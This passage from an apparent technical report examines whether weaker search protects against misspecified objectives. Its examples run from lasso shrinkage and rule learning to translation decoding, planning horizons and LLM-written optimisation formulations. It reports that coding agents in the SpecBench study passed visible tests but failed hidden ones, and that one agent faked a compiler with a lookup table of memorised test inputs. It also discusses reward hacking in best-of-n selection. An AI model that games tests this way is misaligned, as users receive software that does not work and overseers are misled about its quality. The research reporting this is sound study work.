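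A weaker search therefore gave little or no protection against noise, but it lost little accuracy and was much faster. With 100 variables, forward stepwise selection took less than a second for all subset sizes, while the solver took about two hours.

### Shrinkage as the source of the lasso's advantage

The lasso and best subset selection minimise different objectives, so when the lasso predicts better under high noise, that isn't evidence in favour of weak optimisation. The lasso's objective is convex, and standard algorithms can minimise it efficiently. Without noise, one can view the lasso as a heuristic for finding the smallest set of variables that fits, but Hastie and colleagues reject this view for noisy data.

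The objectives differ because the lasso's pulls estimates towards zero, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose a coefficient is truly 1 and the noise in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The squared error of the estimate then averages 1. Halving every estimate lowers that average to 0.5, because the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. If the true coefficient is 5, halving raises the average from 1 to 6.5. Shrinkage therefore helps when the signal is weak and harms when it is strong, which matches the simulations.

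Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, point out that if no variable has any real effect, the best subset has the largest prediction error of all least-squares fits with the same number of variables or fewer. For example, suppose three uncorrelated variables on the same scale have true coefficients of zero and estimates of 2, −1 and 0.5. An exact search for one variable picks the first, and the squared error of its coefficient is 4. Picking a variable at random would give an average squared error of 1.75. Forward stepwise selection also picks the first variable, since it starts with the best single fit. It searches less thoroughly than an exact method, but it also chooses variables by how well they fit the data, so it selects the same noise.

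Halving the chosen coefficient reduces the error from 4 to 1, whichever method found it. Mazumder and colleagues made this kind of correction part of the exact problem:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖, with at most k nonzero coefficients in β.

The first term measures the fit to the sample, and λ sets the amount of shrinkage. They tried both the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and the Euclidean length for ‖β‖. A mixed-integer solver can find a provably best solution in either case.

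In a simulation with 40 observations and 60 variables, five of which had real effects, best subset selection without shrinkage predicted poorly when noise was high. The version with shrinkage predicted about as well as the better of the lasso and *ridge regression*, while using fewer variables than the lasso. Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients but normally keeps every variable. When noise was low, the best value of λ was close to zero, and the result coincided with ordinary best subset selection.

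Ridge regression predicted best at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, and its shrinkage seems to have helped more than the fact that it does not search for variables. Mazumder and colleagues blame the overfitting on both the aggressive search and the lack of shrinkage, but their own method kept the search, added shrinkage, and corrected most of the overfitting. Forward stepwise selection weakened the search without adding shrinkage, and in the simulations by Hastie and colleagues it did no better than best subset selection under high noise.

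Shrinkage also makes the lasso more stable. For a fixed penalty, its predictions change continuously with the data, whereas those of best subset and forward stepwise selection jump when a different variable enters the model. The two selection methods also fit noise more than the number of chosen variables suggests. The lasso's stability comes from the penalty in its objective, much as the barrier term provides stability in an interior-point run, so an exact solver preserves it.

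Too much shrinkage hurts prediction when the signal is strong, so Hastie and colleagues also tested a *relaxed lasso*, which mixes the lasso's coefficients with unshrunk coefficients for the same variables, in proportions chosen on the validation sample. In nearly all of their simulations, it predicted as well as or better than the other methods. *Rejoinder* (2020), their reply to a published discussion of the work, reports general agreement that the lasso suits high noise and best subset selection suits low noise. They add that the relaxed lasso and best subset selection with a squared penalty both work well over a wider range of noise levels.

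These methods use validation data to set the amount of shrinkage. But with 50 observations and 1,000 variables, all the methods sometimes predicted worse than the plain average when noise was high. Best subset selection did especially badly, although its solver had rarely proved its solutions optimal in that setting.

### Oversearching in rule learning

Rule learning gives more direct evidence that a stronger search can do harm. A rule learner looks for conditions that predict a class, such as "if a customer has a steady income and no missed payments, the loan will be repaid". It usually builds a rule one condition at a time. A greedy learner keeps only the best partial rule at each step, while a *beam search* keeps several, so a wider beam examines more rules. Here the extracted objective is a score computed from the training data, and the true objective is accuracy on new cases.

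Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, compared searches of different widths on real datasets. On many of them, wider searches found rules that were less accurate on new cases. They called this *oversearching*. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it doesn't require complex rules, because a wide search can find a short rule that looks excellent by chance.

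One common score is the Laplace estimate, (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), where p is the number of training cases a rule gets right and n is the number it gets wrong. A good rule that is right in 45 of 50 cases scores 46/52, or 0.885. A rule that is right in all 8 of the cases it covers scores 9/10, or 0.9, so the learner prefers it to the first rule.

Now suppose that many candidate rules cover 8 cases each but are no better than a coin toss. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all 8 right. If their results are independent, a search that examines 10 of them has about a 4% chance of finding one that gets all 8 right, and a search that examines 1,000 has a 98% chance. The search then picks that rule, whose true accuracy is 50%, over one with about 90% accuracy. This is the optimizer's curse with options of unequal reliability, and here a narrower search helps, provided it still finds the good rule.

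A different score removes the problem in this example without narrowing the search. The *m-estimate* adds m imaginary cases, half of them right and half wrong when both classes are equally common. The Laplace estimate is the same formula with m = 2. With m = 10, the good rule scores 50/60, or 0.833, and a rule with 8 perfect cases scores 13/18, or 0.722. The good rule therefore scores higher than any rule with 8 perfect cases, however many of them the search examines. To beat its score, a coin-toss rule with no mistakes would have to cover more than 20 cases, and the chance of that is below one in a million for any one rule. Raising m is another form of shrinkage, since it pulls scores based on little data further towards one half.

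Janssen and Fürnkranz (2009), in *A Re-evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, tested whether oversearching depends on the evaluation function by combining a range of functions with greedy, beam and exhaustive search. For some functions, typically those that did badly with greedy search, stronger search consistently improved the results with no sign of oversearching.

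Their explanation is that a score in rule learning is often used both to measure how well a finished rule predicts and to estimate whether an unfinished rule is worth extending. A greedy learner needs that estimate because it discards all but one partial rule at each step. An exhaustive learner examines the extensions anyway, so it only needs to score finished rules. A score tuned for greedy search can therefore be the wrong objective for exhaustive search, and a fair comparison has to give each method a score that suits it. Running both on the same score tests what happens when someone replaces the search but keeps the objective.

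Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a compromise called *layered search*, which starts with greedy search and widens it in stages until a stopping criterion is met. Its rules were often more accurate than those from either greedy search or a moderately wide beam, so some widening was useful on the datasets they tested, even with an imperfect score.

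## Truncated search and early stopping

Layered search limits how many partial rules a learner keeps at each step, so it can miss a rare mistake that scores highly. Some methods limit how many steps ahead they look, which avoids relying on distant predictions. Others limit how long they go on improving a score, which keeps the result closer to where the search began.

### Beam search and exact search in translation

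A neural translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the source sentence and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This probability is the extracted objective, while the true objective is the quality of the translation.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows far too many possible translations to list, so translation systems of the late 2010s generally used beam search, which is also used in rule learning. Beam search extends n partial translations by every possible token, keeps the n most probable results and repeats. Finished translations stay on the list with their probability unchanged. The search ends when the most probable entry on the list is a finished translation.

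Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared this with an exact search. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so an exact search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. The table shows their results for 2,169 sentences translated from English into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

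| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

In the main experiment, the model assigned its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully tuned model still did this for 25.8% of sentences.

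Few comparisons of strong and weak search on the same objective favour the weak one so clearly. However, greedy search, the weakest method, found less probable and worse translations than the beam of 10. Quality fell only with beams wider than 10, as the translations became too short.

### The length bias

Multiplying token probabilities puts long translations at a disadvantage. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, including the marker that ends it, and each has a probability of 0.7. The translation's probability is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the end marker has a probability of only 0.001 as the first token, the empty translation is still more probable than the good one.

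A beam of 10 drops the empty translation after the first step if at least ten other first tokens are more probable. A much wider beam may keep it. Its probability then stays at 0.001 while the probabilities of the longer candidates fall, and by the twentieth token it is the most probable candidate. The small random search in the earlier single-outlier example missed the error by luck, but a narrow beam misses this one systematically because the empty translation ranks low at the first step and rises to the top only when the other candidates are much longer.

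To test this explanation, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the beam's. On the 48% of the test set where this was feasible, both methods had a BLEU score of 37.0, while exact search without the restriction scored 27.2. Exact search therefore did not lower the score when it compared only translations of equal length. Exact search restricted to the length of the human translation, which a real system would not know, scored 37.9.

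Simpler corrections worked less well. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still far too short. Dividing the log-probability by the translation's length fixed this, and exact search then scored 36.4. Beam search scored 36.3 with the same correction and 37.0 without any correction.

### Choosing by expected similarity

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the fault lies in choosing the single most probable translation. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so each wording has a tiny probability. For German and English news, 1,000 random samples from their models covered only about 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. An empty translation can be more probable than any one good wording and still be very rare. Depending on the languages, the 1,000 samples included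 an empty translation for 3% to 33% of test sentences, and in those cases it appeared only about 1.2 times on average.

They propose *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which chooses the translation that is most similar on average to the other translations the model might produce. Suppose the samples are "the meeting starts at noon", "the meeting begins at noon", "the meeting will start at noon" and an empty translation. Each sentence shares most of its words with the other two, while the empty translation shares none, so it is not chosen even if it is slightly more probable than any of the sentences.

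Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and measured similarity with METEOR, another score based on overlap between texts. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, the method averaged 26.0 METEOR points on the test sets, against 24.3 for beam search. The gain came from translating into those languages, and beam search was slightly ahead when translating from them into English. For German, beam search scored higher, at 37.1 to 34.4. Using METEOR both to choose and to evaluate the translations may have favoured the new method.

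The comparison still weakens the case for truncated search. An objective that measures similarity gives an empty translation a low score, so a method can avoid choosing it without relying on the search missing it by accident.

### Exact search on better objectives

If exact search is harmful only because the probabilities are a poor guide to quality, it should do little harm where they are a good guide. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of model on 90 languages. The models produce the right form of a word, such as the German genitive plural "Brüder" from "Bruder", a task that almost always has one correct answer.

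With the Transformer, the kind of network that most current language models use, the empty string was never the most probable output. Greedy search nearly always found the optimum, and its accuracy was 90.34%, against 90.37% for exact search. With a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older design, the optimum was empty in 2% of cases overall, and exact search was slightly less accurate than greedy search, at 85.6% against 86.0%. For Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, that model's optimum was empty in 81% of cases.

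Forster and colleagues suggest that translation suffers more either because a sentence has many correct translations or because even large training sets are too small for the task. Their results do not show which explanation is correct.

Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, changed how they trained the model so that it could allow for many correct translations of a sentence. In a standard model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so two equally good wordings have to share the probability. Stahlberg and Kumar instead gave each token a separate probability of being a valid continuation, so two good tokens could both come close to 1. A weight in the training formula controlled the penalty on tokens other than the one in the training example.

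For German to English, exact search scored 23.7 BLEU points with the standard model, while a beam of four scored 39.6. With a low weight, exact search scored 39.1 and the beam 39.3. The low weight therefore removed nearly all of the harm from exact search, although the beam remained slightly ahead in all six translation directions. With a high weight, exact search again found translations that were too short.

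These experiments, from 2019 to 2022, used models built for a single task, so they do not establish how often a current general-purpose language model would rank an empty answer first.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

A planner that looks several steps ahead uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, so early errors carry into later predictions. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 immediately or follow a five-step route to a reward of 10. Its model assigns every step a 100% chance of success, but each step succeeds only 60% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt with no reward. The route is worth 10 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.78, on average. A planner using this model takes the route and gets 0.22 less on average than the immediate reward.

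A planner can guard against this by giving later rewards less weight. A *discount factor* γ multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every step of delay, so a lower γ makes the planner more short-sighted. With γ = 0.6, the planner in the example values the route at 0.78 and takes the immediate reward. But if each step succeeds 90% of the time, the route is worth 5.9, so the planner gives up 4.9 by taking the immediate reward.

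Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate a bound on this trade-off that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015. The true discount factor is γ, and the planner uses a lower one, γ′, with a learned model of how actions change the state. With high probability, the true loss is at most

(γ − γ′)R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) + 2R / (1 − γ′)² × √(log(2SAP/δ) / 2n).

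R is the largest reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of observations for each combination of state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ′ for some model of the environment. The bound fails with probability at most δ.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when γ′ = γ. The part after it is the possible loss from errors in the model, which shrinks as n grows but rises steeply with γ′. If R = 1, the factor in front of the square root is 2 at γ′ = 0, 200 at 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.99. P also increases with γ′, because a planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from.

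The bound explains why a moderate horizon can be best, but it is too loose to identify which one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, yet the bound at γ′ = 0.9 allows a loss of 90 from short-sightedness alone. In an example with ten states, Arumugam and colleagues found that the bound was lowest at an intermediate discount factor only when there were between roughly 50,000 and 900,000 observations per combination.

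In simulations, the effect appeared with far less data. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on random environments with ten states and two actions. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. Intermediate discount factors gave the lowest true loss, and the best factor rose with the amount of data.

They also prove a more general result that resembles the earlier guarantee for exact solvers. If a planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its true loss is at most

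value given up by the restriction + 2d′,

where d′ is the largest amount by which the model misvalues any permitted policy. Without the restriction, the bound is 2d, with d the largest error over all policies. If d is 20, d′ is 5 and the restriction gives up 10 in true value, the bound falls from 40 to 20.

Researchers tested the effect of limiting network size by training networks of different sizes to land a simulated spacecraft, using a learned model of its motion. Larger networks kept performing better in the learned model, but in the actual simulator, performance declined once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units.

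In the simulations with ten states, Arumugam and colleagues computed the best policy for the learned model under the lower discount factor. The protection therefore came from the changed objective, as with the barrier term, rather than from weak optimisation.

### The horizon of a sampling planner

A more recent experiment varied the number of planning steps directly. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of simulated robots and plans by trying out action sequences in it. For each sequence, the planner adds up the predicted rewards and an estimate of the value at its end. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again. The default horizon is 6 steps. The table shows the average reward for other horizons with the same trained model.

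| Task | 6 steps | Best horizon tested | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 at 12 steps | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 at 14 steps | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 at 6 steps | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 at 6 steps | 126.0 |

Looking further ahead than 6 steps helped on two tasks, but looking 20 steps ahead did worse than the default on three of the four. The article attributes the decline to prediction errors that accumulate over the horizon. Weaker search may also have contributed, because the planner sampled the same number of sequences at every horizon, although there are many more possible sequences at 20 steps. Either cause, or both, could explain the result for Finger.

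The article also compared two learned models that scored the same 64 sequences in each of 600 situations. The model with smaller errors ranked the truly best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the other model. Because the candidates were identical, the difference came from the scores.

### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the objective

Jiang and colleagues' bound assumes that the rewards are correct and only the *dynamics*, the predicted effects of actions, are wrong. In *HaM-World*, the agent learned the rewards and values as well as the dynamics, so both kinds of error were present. When a language model misreads a request, the error may be in the rewards alone.

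A short horizon gives no general protection against wrong rewards. Suppose the five-step route reliably leads to a reward of 10, while the immediate reward is worth 0 but the language model scores it as 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner values the route at 9.5 and chooses it. Lowering the factor to 0.6 shortens the horizon and reduces the route's value to 0.78, so the incorrect score of 3 outweighs it and the planner takes the worthless reward.

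The short horizon helps if the misread reward is at the end of the route instead, so we need to know where the error is to tell which case applies. A knapsack problem has no sequence of uncertain steps, so we can learn little about a misread coefficient there from evidence about errors in the dynamics.

### Searching longer against a learned score

A learned score can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported early examples in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example through network size and training length. More capable agents often got a higher flawed reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a certain level.

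The same pattern can arise without training an agent. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and a *reward model* picks the one it scores highest. The reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. A larger n means a longer search against the same score.

A small calculation shows how quality can rise and then fall. Suppose all possible answers are ranked by score from 0 to 1, so that an answer at 0.8 scores higher than 80% of them, and an answer's true quality equals its rank, except that the answers with the very highest scores are worthless. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answer.

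| Answers drawn | Average rank by score | Quality if the top 5% are worthless | Quality if the top 1% are worthless | Quality if the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

As in the earlier example with one bad outlier, a short search usually misses the worthless answers and a long one usually finds them.

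Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse the possible shapes of this curve in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As n grows, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality.

That claim is too broad. Suppose an answer has quality 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.7 or above 0.999, and quality 0 otherwise. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer is 0.20 with one draw, 0.24 with two, 0.04 with ten and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that condition, a decline in quality does not prove that further search would be harmful.

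In an experiment with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues used a score that was accurate except at the top, where they reversed its relation to quality. As n grew, the average quality of the answers chosen by best-of-n rose and then fell. They also tried a softer rule that applies the exponential mechanism to the n answers. With only the top 5% reversed, the best setting of this rule improved average quality by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached about 50.

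In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on comparisons between answers, and in some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the measure of true quality. With some of the small models, true quality again rose and then fell. When a small model's score was at odds with quality throughout, drawing an answer without any selection worked best. Because the measure of true quality was also a model's prediction, the experiment is more direct evidence of how two learned scores diverge than of how people would judge the answers.

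### Longer search by coding agents

Coding agents search by writing a program, running tests and revising the code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might use both in one query.

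Zhao and colleagues measured the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the difference was larger for weaker models and longer programs. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

More search did not remove the difference, which stayed above zero at every step for the typical run and often grew among the worst tenth of runs. The search method had no consistent effect. Keeping only the program with the best visible score so far produced the largest difference for one coding agent, but another agent did better with this method than with one that explores several branches.

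The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates is a form of disappointment, and it can grow while the program improves. If further work raises the visible pass rate from 60% to 100% and the hidden one from 50% to 70%, the difference rises from 10 to 30 points, but the user has a better program. The results show that more search does not make the visible score trustworthy, but they do not show that stopping earlier would have produced better software. Showing that would require comparing the hidden pass rates at the earlier and later steps.

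### Choosing when to stop

The best stopping point cannot be determined from the score alone. In the table for best-of-n sampling, the average rank rises identically with more draws whether the top answers are worthless or excellent. The best number of draws is four if the top 5% are worthless and nine or ten if the top 1% are. If the score is accurate, more draws always help, and stopping at four instead of 100 lowers quality from 0.99 to 0.80.

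Khalaf and colleagues therefore use a sample of answers whose score and true quality are both known. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this sample to estimate how average quality changes with n and to look for the point where it stops rising. For the softer selection rule, this is where score and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected answers. When human ratings are too expensive, they suggest using a slower, more accurate model as the judge. One calibration can serve many later searches, as long as the score's errors stay similar.

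The same evidence can often support a better remedy than stopping early. If the sample shows that the top-scoring 5% of answers are worthless, one can exclude them and choose the highest-scoring answer that remains. With many draws, average quality then approaches 0.95, compared with 0.62 for the best stopping point. Stopping early is still useful when the sample is large enough to show that quality falls but too small to show which answers cause the fall.

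Someone who sends a single planning request to a solver usually has no such sample. A company that schedules deliveries every day could build one by comparing the predicted and actual values of its earlier plans. Some of those plans would have to come from shorter or weaker searches, because results from full searches alone do not show how well a plan would have worked if the search had stopped earlier.

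### Mixed-integer solvers with a tolerance or time limit

A mixed-integer solver that stops early still returns a plan that satisfies the whole-number requirement, unlike an interior-point run. Users can set branch-and-bound to stop once its bound is at most a chosen percentage above the value of the best plan found so far.

In the knapsack where the language model reads C as 24, the first bound is 49.2. If the solver has already found B and C, worth 48, the bound is only 2.5% higher. A tolerance of 5% would end the run there, skipping the rest of the proof but returning the same packing as a complete run. The tolerance would have to be at least 64% for the solver to accept A with that bound.

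A larger example shows which errors a small tolerance could avoid. Suppose a user can fund 50 of 100 projects. Ninety-nine are worth 10 each, and one is worth nothing, but the language model values it at 100. An exact solver funds the worthless project and 49 others, for an extracted value of 590 and a true loss of 10. The best plan without the worthless project has an extracted value of 500. With a tolerance of 1%, the solver cannot stop at that plan, because 590 is 18% more than 500. It could stop there only if the language model valued the worthless project at 15 or less, and even then it may fund the worthless project.

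A tolerance of 18% would allow the solver to stop at the better plan, but also at much worse ones. If the language model had read every project correctly, the solver could stop with only 43 good projects, worth 430 instead of 500. The user would risk losing 70 for a chance to avoid losing 10.

A time limit can stop the solver much further from the optimum, but the early plans come from the same faulty objective. In the knapsack with C misread as 240, the first relaxation packs all of C and a fraction of A. A simple way to get a feasible plan is to drop the fraction, leaving only C. If time runs out at that point, the user gets a plan with a true value of 3 instead of the 27 from a complete run.

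## Which language-model errors a weaker method absorbs

In the last example, a time limit did harm because the language model had read C's value as 240. The same limit could have helped with a different mistake, so its effect depends on which mistakes language models make when they turn a request into a formula.

### Five groups of objective errors

*OptArgus* includes a list of such mistakes, compiled by operations-research experts. The list has 18 types of objective error in five groups, and the table gives one example from each group.

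| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong goal or direction | A delivery firm wants to shorten its longest route, but the formula minimises the total distance. |
| Missing, extra or repeated terms, or a wrong sign on one term | A staffing plan leaves out the cost of laying people off. |
| Coefficients, time periods or units on the wrong item | The formula charges a van's fixed cost for every road it drives on, instead of once per van. |
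| Wrong combination of several goals | The formula adds costs in money to emissions in tonnes, with a weight of 1 on each. |
| Wrong mathematical form | The formula spreads the price of a truck over the tonnes it carries, although one extra tonne can require a second truck. |

The first group also includes confusion between rules and preferences. In one example from the list, a chemical tank must never fall below a safety level, but the formula only charges a penalty for any shortfall. If keeping a unit in stock costs 3 and the penalty is 2 per unit short, running the tank low is cheaper under the formula. An exact solver would let the level drop, and so would a greedy rule that compares the two costs unit by unit.

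None of the 18 types is simply a number misread from the request, such as 24 instead of 3. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) lists mistakes in extracting numbers separately from wrong objectives. Such a mistake can affect the objective or a constraint.

### How often formulations run but are wrong

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 190 retail inventory problems in which 10 to 30 constraints interact, and asked language models for solver code. They generally counted a formulation as correct if its optimal value was within 0.01% of the right one. They also used MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing set of shorter problems. The table shows the results when the models wrote the code directly.

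| Problems | Model | Returned a plan | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% |

Few of the wrong retail formulations produced values close to the correct ones. Accepting any value within 1% of the correct one raised the share of correct answers to only 26.8% for Claude and 3.7% for DeepSeek. With a structured prompt, automatic checks and repairs, Claude's code returned a plan for every retail problem, but only 31.1% of the values were correct.

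On a benchmark of industrial problems, Zhou and colleagues found more formulations that ran but misrepresented the request than formulations that failed to run. They then had the language model review its own work three times, which fixed 66.7% of the failures to run but only 21.4% of the misrepresentations.

These figures combine errors in the objective with errors in the rest of the formulation, but *OptArgus* separates them. Experts examined 6,292 formulations that 13 models wrote for 484 problems and recorded where the errors were.

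| Location of the error | Formulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 17.9% |
| Code that does not match the written mathematics | 675 | 10.7% |
| Constraints | 571 | 9.1% |
| Objective | 92 | 1.5% |

A formulation can appear in more than one row. When the direction was reversed only in the code, the experts counted it as a code error, so more than 1.5% of solvers may have received a wrong objective. Peran and colleagues also rank wrong objectives last among the common errors, after constraints, variable types and misread numbers. Objective errors may be more common in practice, because benchmark problems usually state the goal and all the figures, while real requests often leave out part of what the user values.

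The rates are uncertain for other reasons too. Peran and colleagues report that between 15% and 54% of the reference answers in benchmarks are wrong, although Lian and colleagues checked theirs by hand. A wrong formulation can also give the correct optimal value. For some of the models in *OptArgus*, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the correct value still contained an error. In one example from *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025), a language model found only two of the four constraints in an aircraft assignment problem, yet the optimal value was correct.

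A language model's code may implement a different formula from the one it wrote out, so reading the formula is not a reliable check. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the formulas with the code for 3,034 problems and language models of six sizes. Before any repairs, they could confirm that the two described the same problem in only 43.2% of cases.

### Errors against methods

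We cannot tell from error rates alone whether a weaker method would have done better. Lian and colleagues, for example, had the models write code for the Gurobi solver, so their results do not show how a greedy rule would have done with the same formulas. The table below is therefore based on reasoning about how the methods work, not on experiments. The last column applies only to problems with continuous variables.

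| Error | Exact solver | Greedy heuristic | Truncated search | Interior-point run stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values multiplied by the same positive number | Same plan | Same plan | Same plan if the tolerance is a percentage | Same plan if the tolerance is a percentage |
| Same amount added to every plan | Same plan | Same plan | A percentage tolerance may accept a much worse plan | A percentage tolerance may stop the run sooner |
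| Direction reversed | Worst plan | Bad plan, often the worst | Usually less bad with less search | Between the central point and the worst plan |
| Cost missing from a combination | Picks the combination if it scores highest | Avoids it only if the first choices lead elsewhere | Avoids it only if the search does not reach it | May still use part of it |
| Cost missing from one item | Picks the item if it belongs to the top-scoring plan | Picks it if it ranks early | Depends on the order of search | Tends to use too much of it |
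| Value counted twice or put on the wrong item | Plan changes if another plan now has the highest total | Plan can change if the order of the items changes | Depends on which plans the search reaches | Plan shifts gradually |
| Wrong weights between goals | Best plan for the wrong balance | Applies the wrong balance at each step | May find a better balance by chance | Less extreme plan |
| Fixed cost spread over units | May split a load that should stay together | May split it too | May keep it together by chance | Usually splits it |

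### Errors that preserve the ranking of plans

Zhang and colleagues treat two formulations as equivalent if they allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. This definition suits exact solvers because the ranking alone determines which plans are best.

The greedy rule can fail even when the language model's errors leave the ranking of whole packings correct. If B and C are both worth 26 but the language model writes 24 for both, all five packings keep their order, and the exact solver still finds the best one, worth 52. The greedy rule packs A instead, as it did when only B had this error, and falls 22 short of the best value.

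An inaccurate formula can also be harmless. Refai and Ahmed measure errors in the objective by the root-mean-square difference between the extracted and correct values over a sample of inputs. Over the five feasible packings, doubling every value gives an error of about 29.5 but does not change which packing is chosen. Misreading C as 24 when it is worth 3 gives a smaller error, 13.3, but makes the exact solver choose a packing worth 3 less than the best one.

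Adding the same amount to every plan's score doesn't change which plan an exact solver chooses, but it can make a solver with a percentage tolerance accept a worse one. Suppose the formula includes a grant of 1,000 that the user receives regardless of what they pack in the knapsack. Without the grant, branch-and-bound needed a tolerance of at least 64% to accept A when the bound was 49.2. With the grant, A scores 1,030 and the bound is 1,049.2, so a tolerance of 2% is enough. The user may then lose 18, even though the formula ranks every packing correctly.

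### A reversed or substituted goal

*OptArgus* illustrates a reversed objective with a plan for buying electricity, where the code maximises the cost instead of minimising it. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatt-hours, and either of two plants can supply all of it, at 20 or 80 per megawatt-hour. An exact solver and a greedy rule that ranks the plants by the same formula both produce a plan that buys everything from the expensive plant, which costs 8,000 instead of 2,000. An interior-point run stopped near the centre of the feasible region would produce a plan that buys about half from each and costs around 5,000. All three plans meet demand, so none looks obviously wrong.

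In the knapsack, reversing the direction of the objective makes the exact solver pack nothing. Searching less reduces the damage but does not produce good packings. The best of the five feasible packings is worth 48. A search that examines one of the five at random gets 25.2 on average. If it examines two and keeps the one that scores better under the reversed objective, the average falls to 15, and if it examines all five, it gets 0.

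When the formula has a related but different goal, the result of a weaker search depends more on luck. Suppose the delivery firm has two vans and wants to keep the longest route short, but the formula minimizes total distance. One plan sends each van 50 km, and another sends them 90 km and 8 km. An exact solver chooses the second plan because its total is 98 km instead of 100, although its longest route is 90 km instead of 50. A solver with a tolerance of 3% could stop at the balanced plan, but it could also stop at a plan with routes of 95 km and 5 km, which also total 100 km.

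### Missing and repeated terms

In the knapsack, suppose B and C are worth 24 each, as the language model wrote, but packing both incurs a penalty of 25 that is missing from the formula. The penalty might arise because B and C are projects that need the same specialist. The exact solver still packs both, so the user gets 23. The greedy rule packs A, which is worth 30.

Now suppose the missing term is a penalty of 10 on A, with no penalty on B or C. The greedy choice is then worth 20 and the exact choice 48. The formula and each method's packing are the same in both cases, and only the location of the omitted penalty differs.

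If p is the cost missing from B and C together and a is the cost missing from A, the greedy choice is worth p − a − 18 more than the exact one, where 18 is the greedy rule's optimality gap.

| Missing from the formula | True value of exact choice (B and C) | True value of greedy choice (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 25 on B and C together | 23 | 30 |
| Penalty of 10 on B and C together | 38 | 30 |
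| Cost of 10 on A | 48 | 20 |
| Penalty of 25 on B and C, and cost of 10 on A | 23 | 20 |
| Cost of 20 on each item packed | 8 | 10 |

In the last row, the greedy rule does better because it packs one item instead of two, but this depends on the item sizes. With many small items, a greedy rule could fill the knapsack with them and incur the omitted cost many times.

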